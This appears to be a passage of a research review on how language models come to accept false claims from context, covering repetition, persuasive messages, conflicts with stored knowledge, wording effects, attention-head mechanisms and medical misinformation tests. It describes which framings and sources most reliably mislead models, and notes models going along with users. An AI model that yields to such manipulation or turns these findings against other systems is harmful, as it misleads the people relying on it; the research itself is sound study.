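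GPT-3.5 affirmed 4 of the 100 statements the first time and 18 by the fiftieth repetition. Asking about each statement only once would have missed most of these affirmations. The increase seems to have been fairly gradual, because a steady climb from 4 to 18 would average 11 affirmations per turn, close to the 12.3 that the researchers counted. If the number had stayed near 4 until the last few repetitions, the average would have been much lower.

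Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement, which the researchers call "reverberation". Kelley reports in *Study*, a University of Arizona news article, that all seven models were more susceptible on obscure topics. In a separate test with increasingly argumentative prompts, DeepSeek-R1 affirmed false statements on 22.2% of turns, but many of its replies were sarcastic and the people labelling them often disagreed. Four of the models corrected all their earlier errors when shown them again in a fresh conversation, though some had made few errors to correct. One would expect this if the errors came from the original conversation. All seven models date from early 2025 or before.

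New arguments work much faster than bare repetition. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, asked six models yes-or-no questions and then showed them up to four messages in favour of the wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote the messages, some of which repeated the claim while others appealed to logic, credibility or emotion. After each message, the researchers asked the question again, outside the conversation, and checked whether the model's first token was "yes" or "no". The table shows how often the models avoided switching from a right answer to a wrong one:

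| Model | General knowledge | Medical research |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 61% | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 58% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 9% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4% | 2% |

For Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest model, 82.5% of the changes in answer came immediately after the first of four messages. Size alone doesn't explain the results, however, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen was more resistant on medical questions than the version ten times larger. As in other tests with fixed answers, a model that switched its answer may only have been going along with the user.

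### Long conversations and long documents

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied much larger amounts of text but measured opinions rather than facts. Its questions concern moral dilemmas, risky requests that a model might refuse, and political issues such as gun control. A model that changes its position on gun control has not adopted a false claim, but the results still help show how the amount of text affects a model's answers.

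In one set of experiments, a second model argued against the first model's position for ten rounds. When both models could argue however they liked, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 55% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 25%. When the second model relied on relevant information, the figures were 73% and 27%. Most changes in stated position came in the early rounds, but the actions a model chose when it had a task to complete kept changing as the conversation went on.

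In other experiments, models read political texts without anyone trying to persuade them. Grok 4 then changed its position on 27% of the survey questions, GPT-5 on 14% and the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7%. Geng and colleagues compared the effects of reading 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens. More reading generally produced more change with conservative texts, but with progressive texts a model usually changed its position early or not at all. The models leaned progressive at the start, so they could shift further in the conservative direction.

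The researchers then tried to find out which sentences caused the changes. They gave Grok 4 three conservative texts and asked about ten political topics, thirty cases in all. It changed its position in 90% of cases after reading the full texts, and also in 90% when the 200 sentences most relevant to each topic were blanked out. When it read only the ten most relevant sentences, it changed its position in 77%. Geng and colleagues conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than specific information in it. But ten sentences alone produced most of the effect of a whole book. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its position too rarely in this test to show whether framing or specific information matters more.

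DelusionEval, a Stanford University test that replays harmful conversations, provides some evidence of a similar effect in a newer model and in conversations closer to questions of fact. GPT-5.4 showed more delusion-linked behaviour when it received more of the earlier conversation. The test doesn't isolate the effect of a false claim, because a longer extract differs from a shorter one in many ways.

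### Adoption as updating on evidence

Why would 13 words be enough in one case and fifty repetitions too few in another? One possible explanation comes from research on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its context. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe it as updating on evidence. The model starts with some probability for a hypothesis c and for its opposite c′, and the text changes the odds between them according to Bayes' rule:

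log [ p(c | text) / p(c′ | text) ] = log [ p(c) / p(c′) ] + log [ p(text | c) / p(text | c′) ]

The first term on the right is the starting odds. The second is the evidence: how much more probable the text would be if c were true than if it were false. To turn the result back into a probability:

p(c | text) = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

Suppose c is a false claim, and each passage that the model reads is three times as probable if the claim is true. Every passage then triples the odds. The table compares a claim that the model initially gives a probability of 1%, such as one that contradicts its stored knowledge, with one that starts at 30%, as a plausible novel claim might:

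| Passages read | Starting at 1% | Starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 30% |
| 1 | 3% | 56% |
| 2 | 8% | 79% |
| 3 | 21% | 92% |
| 4 | 45% | 97% |
| 5 | 71% | 99% |
| 6 | 88% | over 99% |

Each passage has the same weight, but the first two hardly affect the less plausible claim. The next three raise it from 8% to 71%, and later passages add little. The more plausible claim exceeds 50% after one passage.

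In practice, each additional example seems to add less evidence than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues therefore model the evidence as proportional to N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples and α sets how quickly the added evidence shrinks. If α is 0.5, sixteen examples provide only four times as much evidence as one.

The researchers tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 examples of an assistant answering as, for instance, a narcissist would. The probability of a narcissistic answer rose slowly, then quickly around the 50% mark, then levelled off. They also pushed the model's activations towards or away from the persona, which in their account changes the starting odds, and this moved the curve as predicted. Across five personas, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 at strengths of push they had not used to fit the curve. But none of the experiments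 tested whether the model would accept a false fact. These ones taught it a way of answering, and a further one taught it to swap the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative".

The account has mixed success with false facts. It can explain why one invented disease is enough, since nothing in the model's stored knowledge makes the disease very unlikely to begin with. Co-STORM's results also roughly fit the curve the account predicts, with a rate that is low at eight words, rises steeply and then levels off. However, the researchers attribute the low rate to the model having too little to write about with only eight words, which would produce the same curve without any updating.

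The repetition results rule out the simplest version, in which every repetition counts equally. If each one raised the odds by only a fifth, fifty of them would take a claim from 1% to almost 99%. But GPT-3.5 affirmed only 18 statements out of 100, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost none. Repetitions must therefore count as very little evidence, which makes sense because a user who says the same thing twice has given no new reason to believe it. The model's own replies probably also matter, since each earlier rejection counts against the claim. The switching back and forth is harder to explain. Random word choice could cause it when the probability is near 50%, but steadily accumulating evidence would soon move the probability away from 50%.

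Huang and colleagues' results neither confirm nor refute the slow-then-sharp pattern. Llama 3.2-3B usually changed its answer after one message, so any slow phase must have happened within that message. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer at turn 4.8 on average on general knowledge, but this is weak evidence of a slow start. The average counts questions on which the model never changed its answer as turn 6, so it mostly reflects how common those questions were. Averages over many questions also hide the shape of the curve, because they would rise smoothly even if a model switched suddenly on each question, but at different turns.

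A proper test would give a model many different amounts of text stating the same false claim and record the probability of the false answer for each amount. The results would also help anyone who tests a model before releasing it because, if the account above is right, one more passage would raise that probability from 1% to only 3%, but from 45% to 71%.

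## How does a model's existing knowledge affect what it accepts?

Early studies seemed to disagree about whether models accept a passage that conflicts with what they have learned. In 2021, researchers found that models often ignored such passages, but in 2023 another group found that newer models accepted them almost every time. The two groups wrote their false passages differently, which probably explains much of the gap, though not all of it.

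### Stubborn and receptive models

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, used software to make true passages false by replacing every mention of a question's answer with another answer of the same type. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. A model given this passage still answered "Germany" when asked whom the United States fought in the First World War.

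The researchers counted only questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage. A model trained on a large set of general questions kept the original answer up to 20% of the time, while one trained on news questions kept it up to 75% of the time. Jeripity Venkata writes that models in the study kept their answers about 47% of the time, but that figure doesn't appear in the paper's main results.

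For *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write each contradicting passage from scratch. One passage states that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites the French government's website and mentions a royal palace. Eight models chose between their stored answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain". On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works, ChatGPT kept its stored answer only 3.7% of the time when it read two such passages and nothing else. This matches the 96% context-following rate that Jeripity Venkata cites. The other models followed the passages 84% to 98% of the time.

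Xie and colleagues also tested the same models on passages with swapped names, and the models then tended to keep their stored answers. This is the best evidence that how a passage is written affects whether a model accepts it. One altered sentence read "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", where the rest of the sentence still pointed to Washington. A passage written from scratch has no such details left over from an original.

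Longpre and colleagues had found something similar when they replaced answers with ones of the wrong type, for example by making the United Nations the guardian of the gates of heaven. When they replaced a number or date with a name, their model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data.

But the two studies differed in other ways. Longpre and colleagues trained their models to answer using retrieved passages, some of which didn't contain the answer. The worse the retrieved passages were, the more the models relied on memory. The models may therefore have learned that passages are often useless. After further training that included swapped passages, one model's memorization ratio fell from 27% to 2% on questions whose answers it had seen in training.

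The 96% figure also includes many cases where ChatGPT replaced a false answer with a true one. When its stored answer was wrong, the new passage supported the correct answer. Before the researchers filtered the questions, ChatGPT's stored answers on PopQA were wrong about as often as they were right (44.4% and 44.6%).

It's also unclear which feature of a well-written passage makes models accept it, since the passages that ChatGPT wrote were longer and cited evidence as well as being consistent. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) compared a single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. The passage made the false answer more likely in all 31 open models tested, by a median of 19 percentage points. In the old Pythia models, unrelated prose of similar length often had about as large an effect, but in newer models it had no consistent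 effect. Elaboration therefore seems to help, although the strongest models need very little of it.

Stored knowledge had a clearer effect when the models also read a passage that agreed with it. Given one agreeing and one contradicting passage, ChatGPT kept its stored answer 43% of the time and GPT-4 65%. For the most popular subjects, GPT-4 kept it about 80% of the time. When Xie and colleagues cut the contradicting passage down to a bare answer, ChatGPT chose that answer 19% of the time instead of 57%. Cutting down the agreeing passage barely changed ChatGPT's choices. At least when the two claims competed, a supporting argument made a large difference only for the one that contradicted what the model had learned.

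### One false sentence and 450 facts

Jeripity Venkata tested this in newer models, using 450 PopQA questions and one false sentence for each. The questions fell into three equal groups by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, which ranged from 27 to 373 in the most obscure group and from 2,893 to 492,490 in the most famous. Page views are a rough stand-in for how often a fact appeared in the training data.

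In one condition, the model read the false sentence and then the question. In another, it answered the question first, and only then did the user supply the false sentence and ask again. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer:

| Model | Sentence alone, all facts | After own answer, obscure facts | After own answer, middle group | After own answer, famous facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
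| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 88% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 86% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 97% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 52% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 79% | 54% |

When given only the sentence, four of the five models gave the false answer almost every time, even for famous facts. The sentence had no supporting detail or evidence, so these models didn't need a persuasive passage. This suggests that the passages with swapped names failed in the earlier studies mainly because they contradicted themselves.

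Once the models had given their own answers, Claude's overall rate fell from 99.1% to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's from 98.4% to 84.0%. Most of the fall came from the more famous facts. Jeripity Venkata estimated the effect of popularity with this equation:

log odds of giving the false answer = a + β × ln(page views + 1)

The constant a sets the starting level, and β was between −0.38 and −0.50, depending on the model. For Claude it was −0.39, so ten times as many page views multiply the odds of a false answer by about 0.41. If Claude gives the false answer 95% of the time for one subject, the equation predicts about 89% for a subject with ten times the page views and 76% for one with a hundred times. The effect is doubtful for Gemini. Its rate barely differed between the three groups, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysis counted answers that matched neither the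 text nor the model's memory as a separate category.

The comparison between the two conditions is flawed because only the second condition's user message began with "New source disagrees". Some of the added resistance may come from this notice of a conflict and not from the model having already answered. The model's earlier answer is also supplied text by then, so a model that repeats it may be following the conversation instead of its stored knowledge. Following the conversation can't easily explain the popularity effect, though, since the models had given an answer in every case.

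A simpler explanation for part of that effect is that models know fewer obscure facts. Without any false sentence, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly, Claude 52% and DeepSeek 40%, so on many questions the false sentence replaced an answer that was already wrong.

Jeripity Venkata also checked whether models resist less when a fact has changed often, measuring change by the number of edits to the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database. Edits didn't predict resistance once popularity was taken into account. But the count covered edits to the whole entry, and most of the questions concerned stable facts, such as who directed a film. Earlier work on facts that change over time had found the opposite, so the result may apply only to stable facts.

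One independent researcher did the study, and nobody appears to have repeated it. The scoring used simple answer matching, which can miss short surnames and miscount rejections. Some of the false sentences were absurd. One made an Assyrian king the father of the American senator Rand Paul, and another credited *Breaking Bad* to a director who had died decades before the series began. On 60 questions, Llama resisted the false sentence on its own, in some cases because it was absurd. Leaving out those questions roughly halved the popularity effect for Llama. The paper's safety discussion also gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for famous facts, but its results show that this is the rate for obscure facts.

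The popularity effect isn't universal either. Fouilhé and colleagues tested false statements about capital cities and found a clear effect in 17 of their 31 models, but none in the largest Qwen3 models. Alibaba trained these on about 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia. With that much training data, even rarely mentioned countries may appear often enough for a model to learn their capitals well. It may also be that the popularity measure, based on general word frequencies, doesn't reflect Qwen3's training data.

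### How the task changes the outcome

The five models in Jeripity Venkata's study followed the false sentence less often when told to use their own knowledge. But that instruction also warned that the document might contain errors, so it's hard to tell how much of the drop came from the warning.

*Task Matters* studied the same question with longer passages. It first established what each of six models believed, counting an answer only if the model gave it consistently to differently worded prompts and rejected the alternative. Each model then received a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to an asteroid impact, a plausible contradiction was that Mars's gravity caused them, and an absurd one was that a dance party did.

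When GPT-5.2 was told to rely on its own knowledge, it chose its stored answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it absurdly, and 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly. When told to answer only from the passage, it sometimes failed to do so, and was about 31 percentage points less accurate with absurd passages than with agreeing ones.

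The results in *Task Matters* look much worse than Jeripity Venkata's, in which GPT-5.5 gave the false answer only 6% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. The two studies tested different models, but they also asked different kinds of questions. The plausible passages in *Task Matters* came from real sources that disagree with each other, on questions with more than one acceptable answer. So although GPT-5.2 failed to report what it had learned, it didn't necessarily adopt anything false. A question about a film's director, as in Jeripity Venkata's test, is much simpler, and one sentence gives a model less reason to reconsider than a passage from a real source does.

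Both studies nevertheless found that models rely on the text even when told not to. Such an instruction can greatly reduce the influence of a false claim, but how well it works depends on the model and how believable the claim is.

### Claims with no stored answer

If stored knowledge protects a model, it should adopt a novel claim more easily than one that contradicts what it knows. Ho and colleagues' three small models fit this pattern. They accepted nearly all passages on subjects they had no prior belief about, but only about half of the ordinary false ones. Longpre and colleagues found a similar difference in the model they later retrained. Its memorization ratio was 27% on questions whose answers had appeared in training and 1.5% on the others.

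Fouilhé and colleagues show that researchers can easily mistake a model's missing knowledge for trust in the text. On average, their models kept the stored answer 58% of the time for a country's official language, but only 7% of the time for a company's founder. Missing knowledge could explain some of this gap, because the smaller models failed to name many of the founders even when the researchers asked without any false statement. GPT-2 and most of the Pythia models also couldn't name any of the book authors in the test, so they had no correct answer to keep.

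Missing knowledge is only part of the explanation, because models also treated some known facts differently from others. They recalled capitals about as well as official languages, but kept the capital they knew only 30% of the time.

Larger models kept their stored answers more often, both in this study and in Longpre and colleagues' experiments. In the latter, the memorization ratio on familiar questions rose from under 15% to at least 50% as models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. This may be partly because larger models know more. Developers' later training also affects how often models keep stored answers, but the direction varies. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the instruction-following versions of Ministral kept stored answers about 21 percentage points more often than their base models, whereas the finished Qwen3 models did so about 13 points less often than theirs.

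There is less evidence that newer models accept novel claims more readily than claims that contradict what they know. Jeripity Venkata compared the questions each model had originally answered correctly with those it had got wrong. In one version of the test, the user's message reminded the model of its original answer. Llama then gave the supplied false answer on 83% of the questions it had got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. For the other four models, the difference was under five percentage points and not statistically significant. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini gave the false answer so often on questions they had got right that they could hardly give it more often on the others.

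Giving a wrong answer is not quite the same as having no stored answer, and obscure questions differ from famous ones in more than whether the model knows the answer. A better test would give the same model matching passages about real and invented subjects. On current evidence, models that resist claims contradicting their stored answers adopt a claim more easily when they have no stored answer. But many leading models resist so little in plain question answering that having a stored answer hardly matters there.

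### What unfamiliar claims do to familiar facts

Novel claims might also affect how a model treats facts that it already knows. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested this in 21 open models. They put 100 statements in the context and then asked whether a real fact was true, false or neither. Some contexts contained well-known fiction, such as the statement that Bikini Bottom, the home of SpongeBob SquarePants, is in the Pacific Ocean. Others contained statements about invented places, drugs or words that the models had probably never seen. The researchers measured how many real facts the models stopped calling true:

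retraction rate = facts called true before but not after ÷ facts called true before

The median rates for two of the three subjects were:

| Statements in the context | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with names resembling real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with names resembling fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| Well-known fiction | 27% | 34% |
| Well-known fiction, only statements true within the story | 17% | 29% |

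The pattern was weaker for statements about which drugs treat which diseases. Even so, unfamiliar claims generally made the models less likely to label real facts as true than familiar fiction did.

The score counts retractions, where a model stops calling a true statement true, so it doesn't measure how often the models adopted the invented claims. A model that reads that Norminsk is in Jamoates and then declines to call "Surat is in India" true hasn't necessarily accepted anything about Norminsk. It may have become more likely to reject statements in general, or treated the text as fiction. The score also counts "neither true nor false" as a retraction, and a hundred nonsense statements could easily make that answer more likely without changing what the model has stored.

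Dies and colleagues also report much lower retraction rates, under 8%, when they measured the models' internal activations. In that experiment, they retrained a probe with the invented statements labelled as true and checked whether it still classified the real facts as true. The low rates suggest that changing the labels barely altered the probe's classification boundary. The models didn't read the invented statements, so the results don't show that a model's internal representation of a fact stays the same after it reads a hundred unfamiliar claims.

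### Does related knowledge protect a fact?

A model can answer a question correctly while having little other knowledge of the subject. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such answers are easier to overturn. The researchers began with 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. One question was which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012 (Marcelo Viana). After the researchers added misleading text, such as other assistants agreeing on a different mathematician, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

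A model can therefore give the same answer every time and still abandon it easily. To predict which answers would last, the researchers asked the model about eight related facts per question on average, such as other details of Viana's career, and calculated a score:

consistency score = p(main answer correct) × [p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ]^(1/m)

Each p in the brackets is the share of attempts on which the model answered a related question correctly, and m is the number of related questions. Raising the product to the power 1/m gives the geometric mean, which falls sharply if the model does badly on even one question. Suppose the model always answers the main question and three of four related questions correctly, but answers the fourth correctly only 10% of the time. Its score is about 0.56, although the ordinary average for the related questions is 0.78.

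The researchers then compared the 35% of questions with the highest scores and the 35% with the lowest, using only questions that the model had answered correctly every time. These are the falls in accuracy when other assistants in the conversation gave the wrong answer or discussed the wrong person:

| Model | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8% | 17.6% |
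| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 22.6% | 11.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 28.3% | 18.7% |

Facts with well-known neighbours were more stable in all four models, and the researchers saw no clear change in the gap across Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. But even the high-scoring facts were still quite vulnerable to interference. Accuracy fell much less in this table than in the opening experiment, where the same Qwen3 model lost two thirds of its correct answers, so that earlier result isn't typical.

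These figures don't establish that the related knowledge itself protects the fact. Models probably know more about famous subjects, so the score may partly reflect popularity. Xu and colleagues' training experiment also gives some reason for doubt. They taught 100 new facts to Qwen2.5-32B. When they trained it on many rewordings of each fact, its average accuracy under interference was 31%. Adding questions based on supporting material raised this only to 33%.

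A different method reached 61% by training the model to give the same answer whatever text surrounded the question. This teaches the model to disregard the surrounding text rather than understand the subject better. It would presumably also make the model harder to correct.

Inconsistent answers to related questions therefore seem a useful warning that a model may accept a false claim. Checking for them predicts resistance better than repeating the main question, because every fact in the comparison was chosen to pass that test. This check may also be more useful in practice than the graded stability measure that Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad proposed, whose effects on behaviour were small, but nobody has compared the two on the same questions.

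### How two answers compete inside a model

Researchers have partly traced how a stored answer and a supplied one compete. A language model consists of many layers, and each layer adds to the activations at every position in the text:

new activations = old activations + attention output + feed-forward output

Feed-forward blocks process each position separately, while attention moves information between positions through many small components called heads. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) summarises research that locates stored facts mainly in the feed-forward blocks. Copying from the context relies on a general mechanism called induction, which continues patterns that appeared earlier in the text. A model can therefore copy a name such as Norminsk without having stored anything about it, which would help explain why novel claims are easy to adopt.

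Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, studied the competition in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They used prompts that stated, for example, that the capital of France is Rome and then asked for the capital. Their account has three stages:

1. In the early layers, feed-forward blocks add information about the words in the prompt, including facts associated with France.
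2. In the middle layers, attention carries the question to the last position, where the model will produce its answer.
3. In the later layers, some heads bring in the stored answer, Paris, while others copy Rome from the prompt.

The researchers call these "memory heads" and "context heads". Each head adds its output to the same running total, so the answer depends on which group contributes more.

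To test this account, they blocked particular connections in the model. In cases where GPT-2 XL answered from memory, blocking the last position's connection to "Rome" made Paris more probable. Blocking its connection to "France" in the false sentence made Paris less probable, which suggests that the model used the country's name to retrieve the stored capital. The false sentence therefore supported the true answer as well as the false one.

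The researchers also removed attention heads from eight models that knew the capitals in question, leaving the rest of each model unchanged. Removing context heads raised the share of answers drawn from stored knowledge from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads raised the share taken from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%.

When the prompt contained both a true and a false statement about the capital, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time. It seems to have copied Paris from the prompt instead of retrieving it from memory. If newer models work similarly, this may be why the models in Xie and colleagues' study kept their stored answers much more often when one of the passages agreed with them. Stored knowledge would then both supply an answer and affect which passage the model copies from.

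According to Fouilhé and colleagues, a 2025 study by Li and colleagues found that a head can switch from one role to the other when the conflict changes slightly. "Memory head" is therefore best understood as describing what a head mostly does in a given test, and removing that head may have different effects in other tests.

*To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes work by Minder and colleagues, who trained models to choose between the context and prior knowledge. They found that shifting one layer's activations along a single direction makes a model rely more on one source or the other, without targeting individual attention heads.

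The timing of the competition between supplied and stored answers seems to be more consistent across models. Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into a provisional answer. In all the model families they examined, including recent ones, the supplied and stored answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. None of this work covers the largest commercial models, whose weights are not public.

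### What a false answer reveals about stored knowledge

A model may repeat a false claim even when it knows the truth well. In the experiments with removed heads, the models gave the false answer about half the time. Most of those answers became correct once the researchers removed the heads that copied from the prompt, so the true answer had been available throughout.

Changing a model's instructions can also show whether it adopts a false claim despite knowing the fact, without any access to its internals. After reading only a false sentence and a question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer for 99% of the famous facts in Jeripity Venkata's study. When told to use its own knowledge, it gave the false answer for none of the famous facts in a smaller sample and 12% of the obscure ones. The 99% rate is therefore a very poor measure of how well the model knew the famous facts.

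The same test is harder to interpret for other models. Llama still gave the false answer for 27% of famous facts and 56% of obscure ones. It may not have known the true answers, or it may have been worse at following the instruction, and the rates alone don't show which. The gap between the two rates suggests that knowledge matters, since the instruction was the same for both kinds of fact.

The wording of the question can matter as much as what the model knows. Fouilhé and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B the same false statements about capitals but ended the prompt either with a question or with the beginning of a sentence, "Of course, the capital of …". The share of answers the model gave from memory differed by 95 percentage points between the two versions. A researcher who had used only one of them would have concluded that the model relies on its memory almost completely or hardly at all,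 depending on the version.

Resisting a false claim is somewhat better evidence that a model knows the fact, but a model can also hold on to a mistake, so Xie and colleagues deliberately kept questions on which a model's stored answer was wrong. To find out whether a model has learned a fact, a tester should ask about it without the false text, ask several related questions, and then show the model the false text and ask for its own knowledge.

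## Which wording, sources and surrounding text make a false claim more acceptable?

Language models are influenced both by wording that gives a reason to believe a claim and by wording that gives little reason. "According to the World Factbook" is a reason to believe a statement about a capital city, because that book is usually right about capitals. A formal or affectionate tone is not much of a reason. Models accept fewer false claims when the speaker hedges or quotes a relative, as a careful reader would, but they accept more when the claim is phrased as a command or as if spoken to a child. A nearby passage about a different subject can also affect whether they accept a claim.

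If accepting a claim means updating on evidence, wording is evidence whenever it accompanies true claims more often than false ones. Formal prose may meet this condition, since reference books are formal and mostly accurate. But anyone can write formally or name the World Factbook, and a model that doesn't look up the source can respond only to the mention of it.

### Nineteen ways to say that London is the capital of France

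Du and colleagues, who used the Eiffel Tower example, compared wordings in a benchmark called EoBench. They took 3,462 facts from PopQA, gave each a false answer of the right type, and used templates to word each false claim in 19 ways. They showed the resulting 65,778 statements to 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

After each statement, a model answered two yes-or-no questions, such as whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is. The researchers counted it as following the statement only if it said no to Paris and yes to London. They asked both questions because the models tended to answer "no", and a model that always does so would otherwise seem to have rejected Paris as the capital. They also asked the questions without any statement and dropped every fact for which a model didn't answer both correctly. Two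 models got so few facts right that the researchers excluded them, leaving 16 models in the results.

The researchers then ranked the wordings by context-following rate and tested whether each one's average rank across the models differed from chance. These are the results for 13 of the 19:

| Wording | Example | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a child | "Okay sweetie, so…" | Above average |
| Command | "Remember that…" | Above average |
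| Formal tone | "The sovereign capital of the French Republic…" | Above average |
| Named authority | "According to the World Factbook…" | Above average |
| Supposition | "Suppose…" | Above average |
| Emotional appeal | "Just accept the truth that…" | Above average |
| Hearsay | "I've heard that…" | No clear difference |
| Strong certainty | "definitely" | No clear difference |
| Sarcasm | "Oh sure, everyone knows…" | No clear difference |
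| Question | "Isn't London…?" | Below average |
| Hedge | "might be" | Below average |
| Someone else's belief | "My brother believes…" | Below average |
| Counterfactual | "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany…" | Below average |

A high rank means a wording works consistently, but the difference in context-following rate could be two percentage points or twenty. The rank also compares each wording with the average of all 19, some of which are very weak, so a command that ranks above average isn't necessarily more effective than simply stating the claim.

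Part of this ranking is reasonable. The models followed a reference book more than a brother, a neighbour or a dentist, and the book is a better source on capitals. They also followed hedged claims less. But they didn't clearly discount hearsay or sarcasm, both of which should make a reader wary. The effects of baby talk, formality and emotion are harder to justify, because these add little or no information about France. Confident wording alone doesn't explain these effects, since adding "definitely" had no clear effect.

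Some wordings may rank high for reasons other than gullibility. Someone who says "suppose London is the capital of France" wants an answer within the supposition, so a model that goes along with it isn't making an error. A model could also read "remember that…" as an instruction to play along, and a yes-or-no answer can't show whether it did. The child-directed wordings differ in more than tone. One asks where the French king lives and immediately supplies the answer, which is close to showing the model how to respond.

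Larger Gemma and Llama models followed the false statements less than smaller ones. The smallest finished Gemma model, with 1 billion parameters, followed nearly all of them. The finished Qwen3 models mostly followed them at a high rate at every size, though the differences between kinds of wording grew with size. Wording also seems to matter more in larger Gemma models.

Models trained to follow instructions generally accepted fewer false statements than their base models. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, whose acceptance rate was 18.1 percentage points higher after that training. This increase fits Fouilhé and colleagues' finding that the finished Qwen3 models kept stored answers less often than their base versions. Du and colleagues suggest that instruction training reduces context-following because it teaches models to attend more closely to the context. But closer attention would more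 naturally increase context-following, so the cause remains unclear.

### Hospital notes and forum posts

Mahmud Omar and colleagues, who ran the test with invented diseases, compared sources on a much larger scale in a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts. The false medical claims came from three collections, which *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes:

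- real hospital discharge notes, each with one false recommendation that two physicians had inserted
- 140 forum posts containing common health myths, which physicians had picked from more than 760
- short invented cases, which two physicians had checked.

The basic prompts asked the models to look for errors. An example in Science-Based Medicine asks the model to review a recommendation and say whether anything in it is medically incorrect. The models still accepted the false claim in 31.7% of 158,000 basic prompts, according to HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*. The rate was 46.1% for hospital notes and 8.9% for forum posts. One altered note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models treated this as ordinary advice.

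The difference led to headlines such as Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, goes further in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, saying that what matters for these models is "less whether a claim is correct than how it is written".

The study doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the notes and the posts contained different claims. Corrections to the health myths on forums have probably circulated too, so the models may have already learned answers to them. The recommendations the physicians inserted were new, and some sounded harmless, such as dissolving a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients. Science-Based Medicine reports that the researchers phrased the same claims in both styles, but this doesn't fit how they assembled the collections.

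Physicians also wrote the invented cases, but the models accepted few of the false claims in them, so clinical writing alone can't be enough to make models accept a false claim. A fair test of style would present the same claim as both a discharge note and a forum post.

The researchers also tested each claim with ten kinds of bad argument. Eight of these lowered acceptance or made no significant difference. Saying that a claim was popular lowered acceptance the most, to 11.9%. The models were good at recognising such arguments, and a phrase like "everyone says this works" may have made them more likely to reject the claim.

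Only two kinds of argument raised acceptance overall. An endorsement by a senior clinician raised it to about 35%, and a warning that one bad consequence would lead to another raised it to 34%. Both increases were small, and neither argument made much difference to acceptance of the forum myths.

The effect of the endorsement is also uncertain because the question changed along with it. In Science-Based Medicine's example, the prompt that mentions the clinician asks whether the statement is correct, while the basic prompt asks whether it contains an error. A model with a slight tendency to say yes would reject the claim in the basic version and accept it in the endorsed one. If these examples are typical, that tendency could account for much of a three-point difference.

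The differences between models were far larger. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while Gemma-3-4B accepted 63.6%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged over 45%, and those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. Models with extra medical training did consistently worse than general ones, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*.

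### Which arguments change a model's answer

In *The Earth Is Flat because...* (2024), Rongwu Xu and colleagues generated misleading texts that argued for false claims by appealing to logic, credibility or emotion. They found that persuasive framing substantially influenced what models accepted. Huang and colleagues later used the same three appeals, and other researchers have since compared a wider range of strategies.

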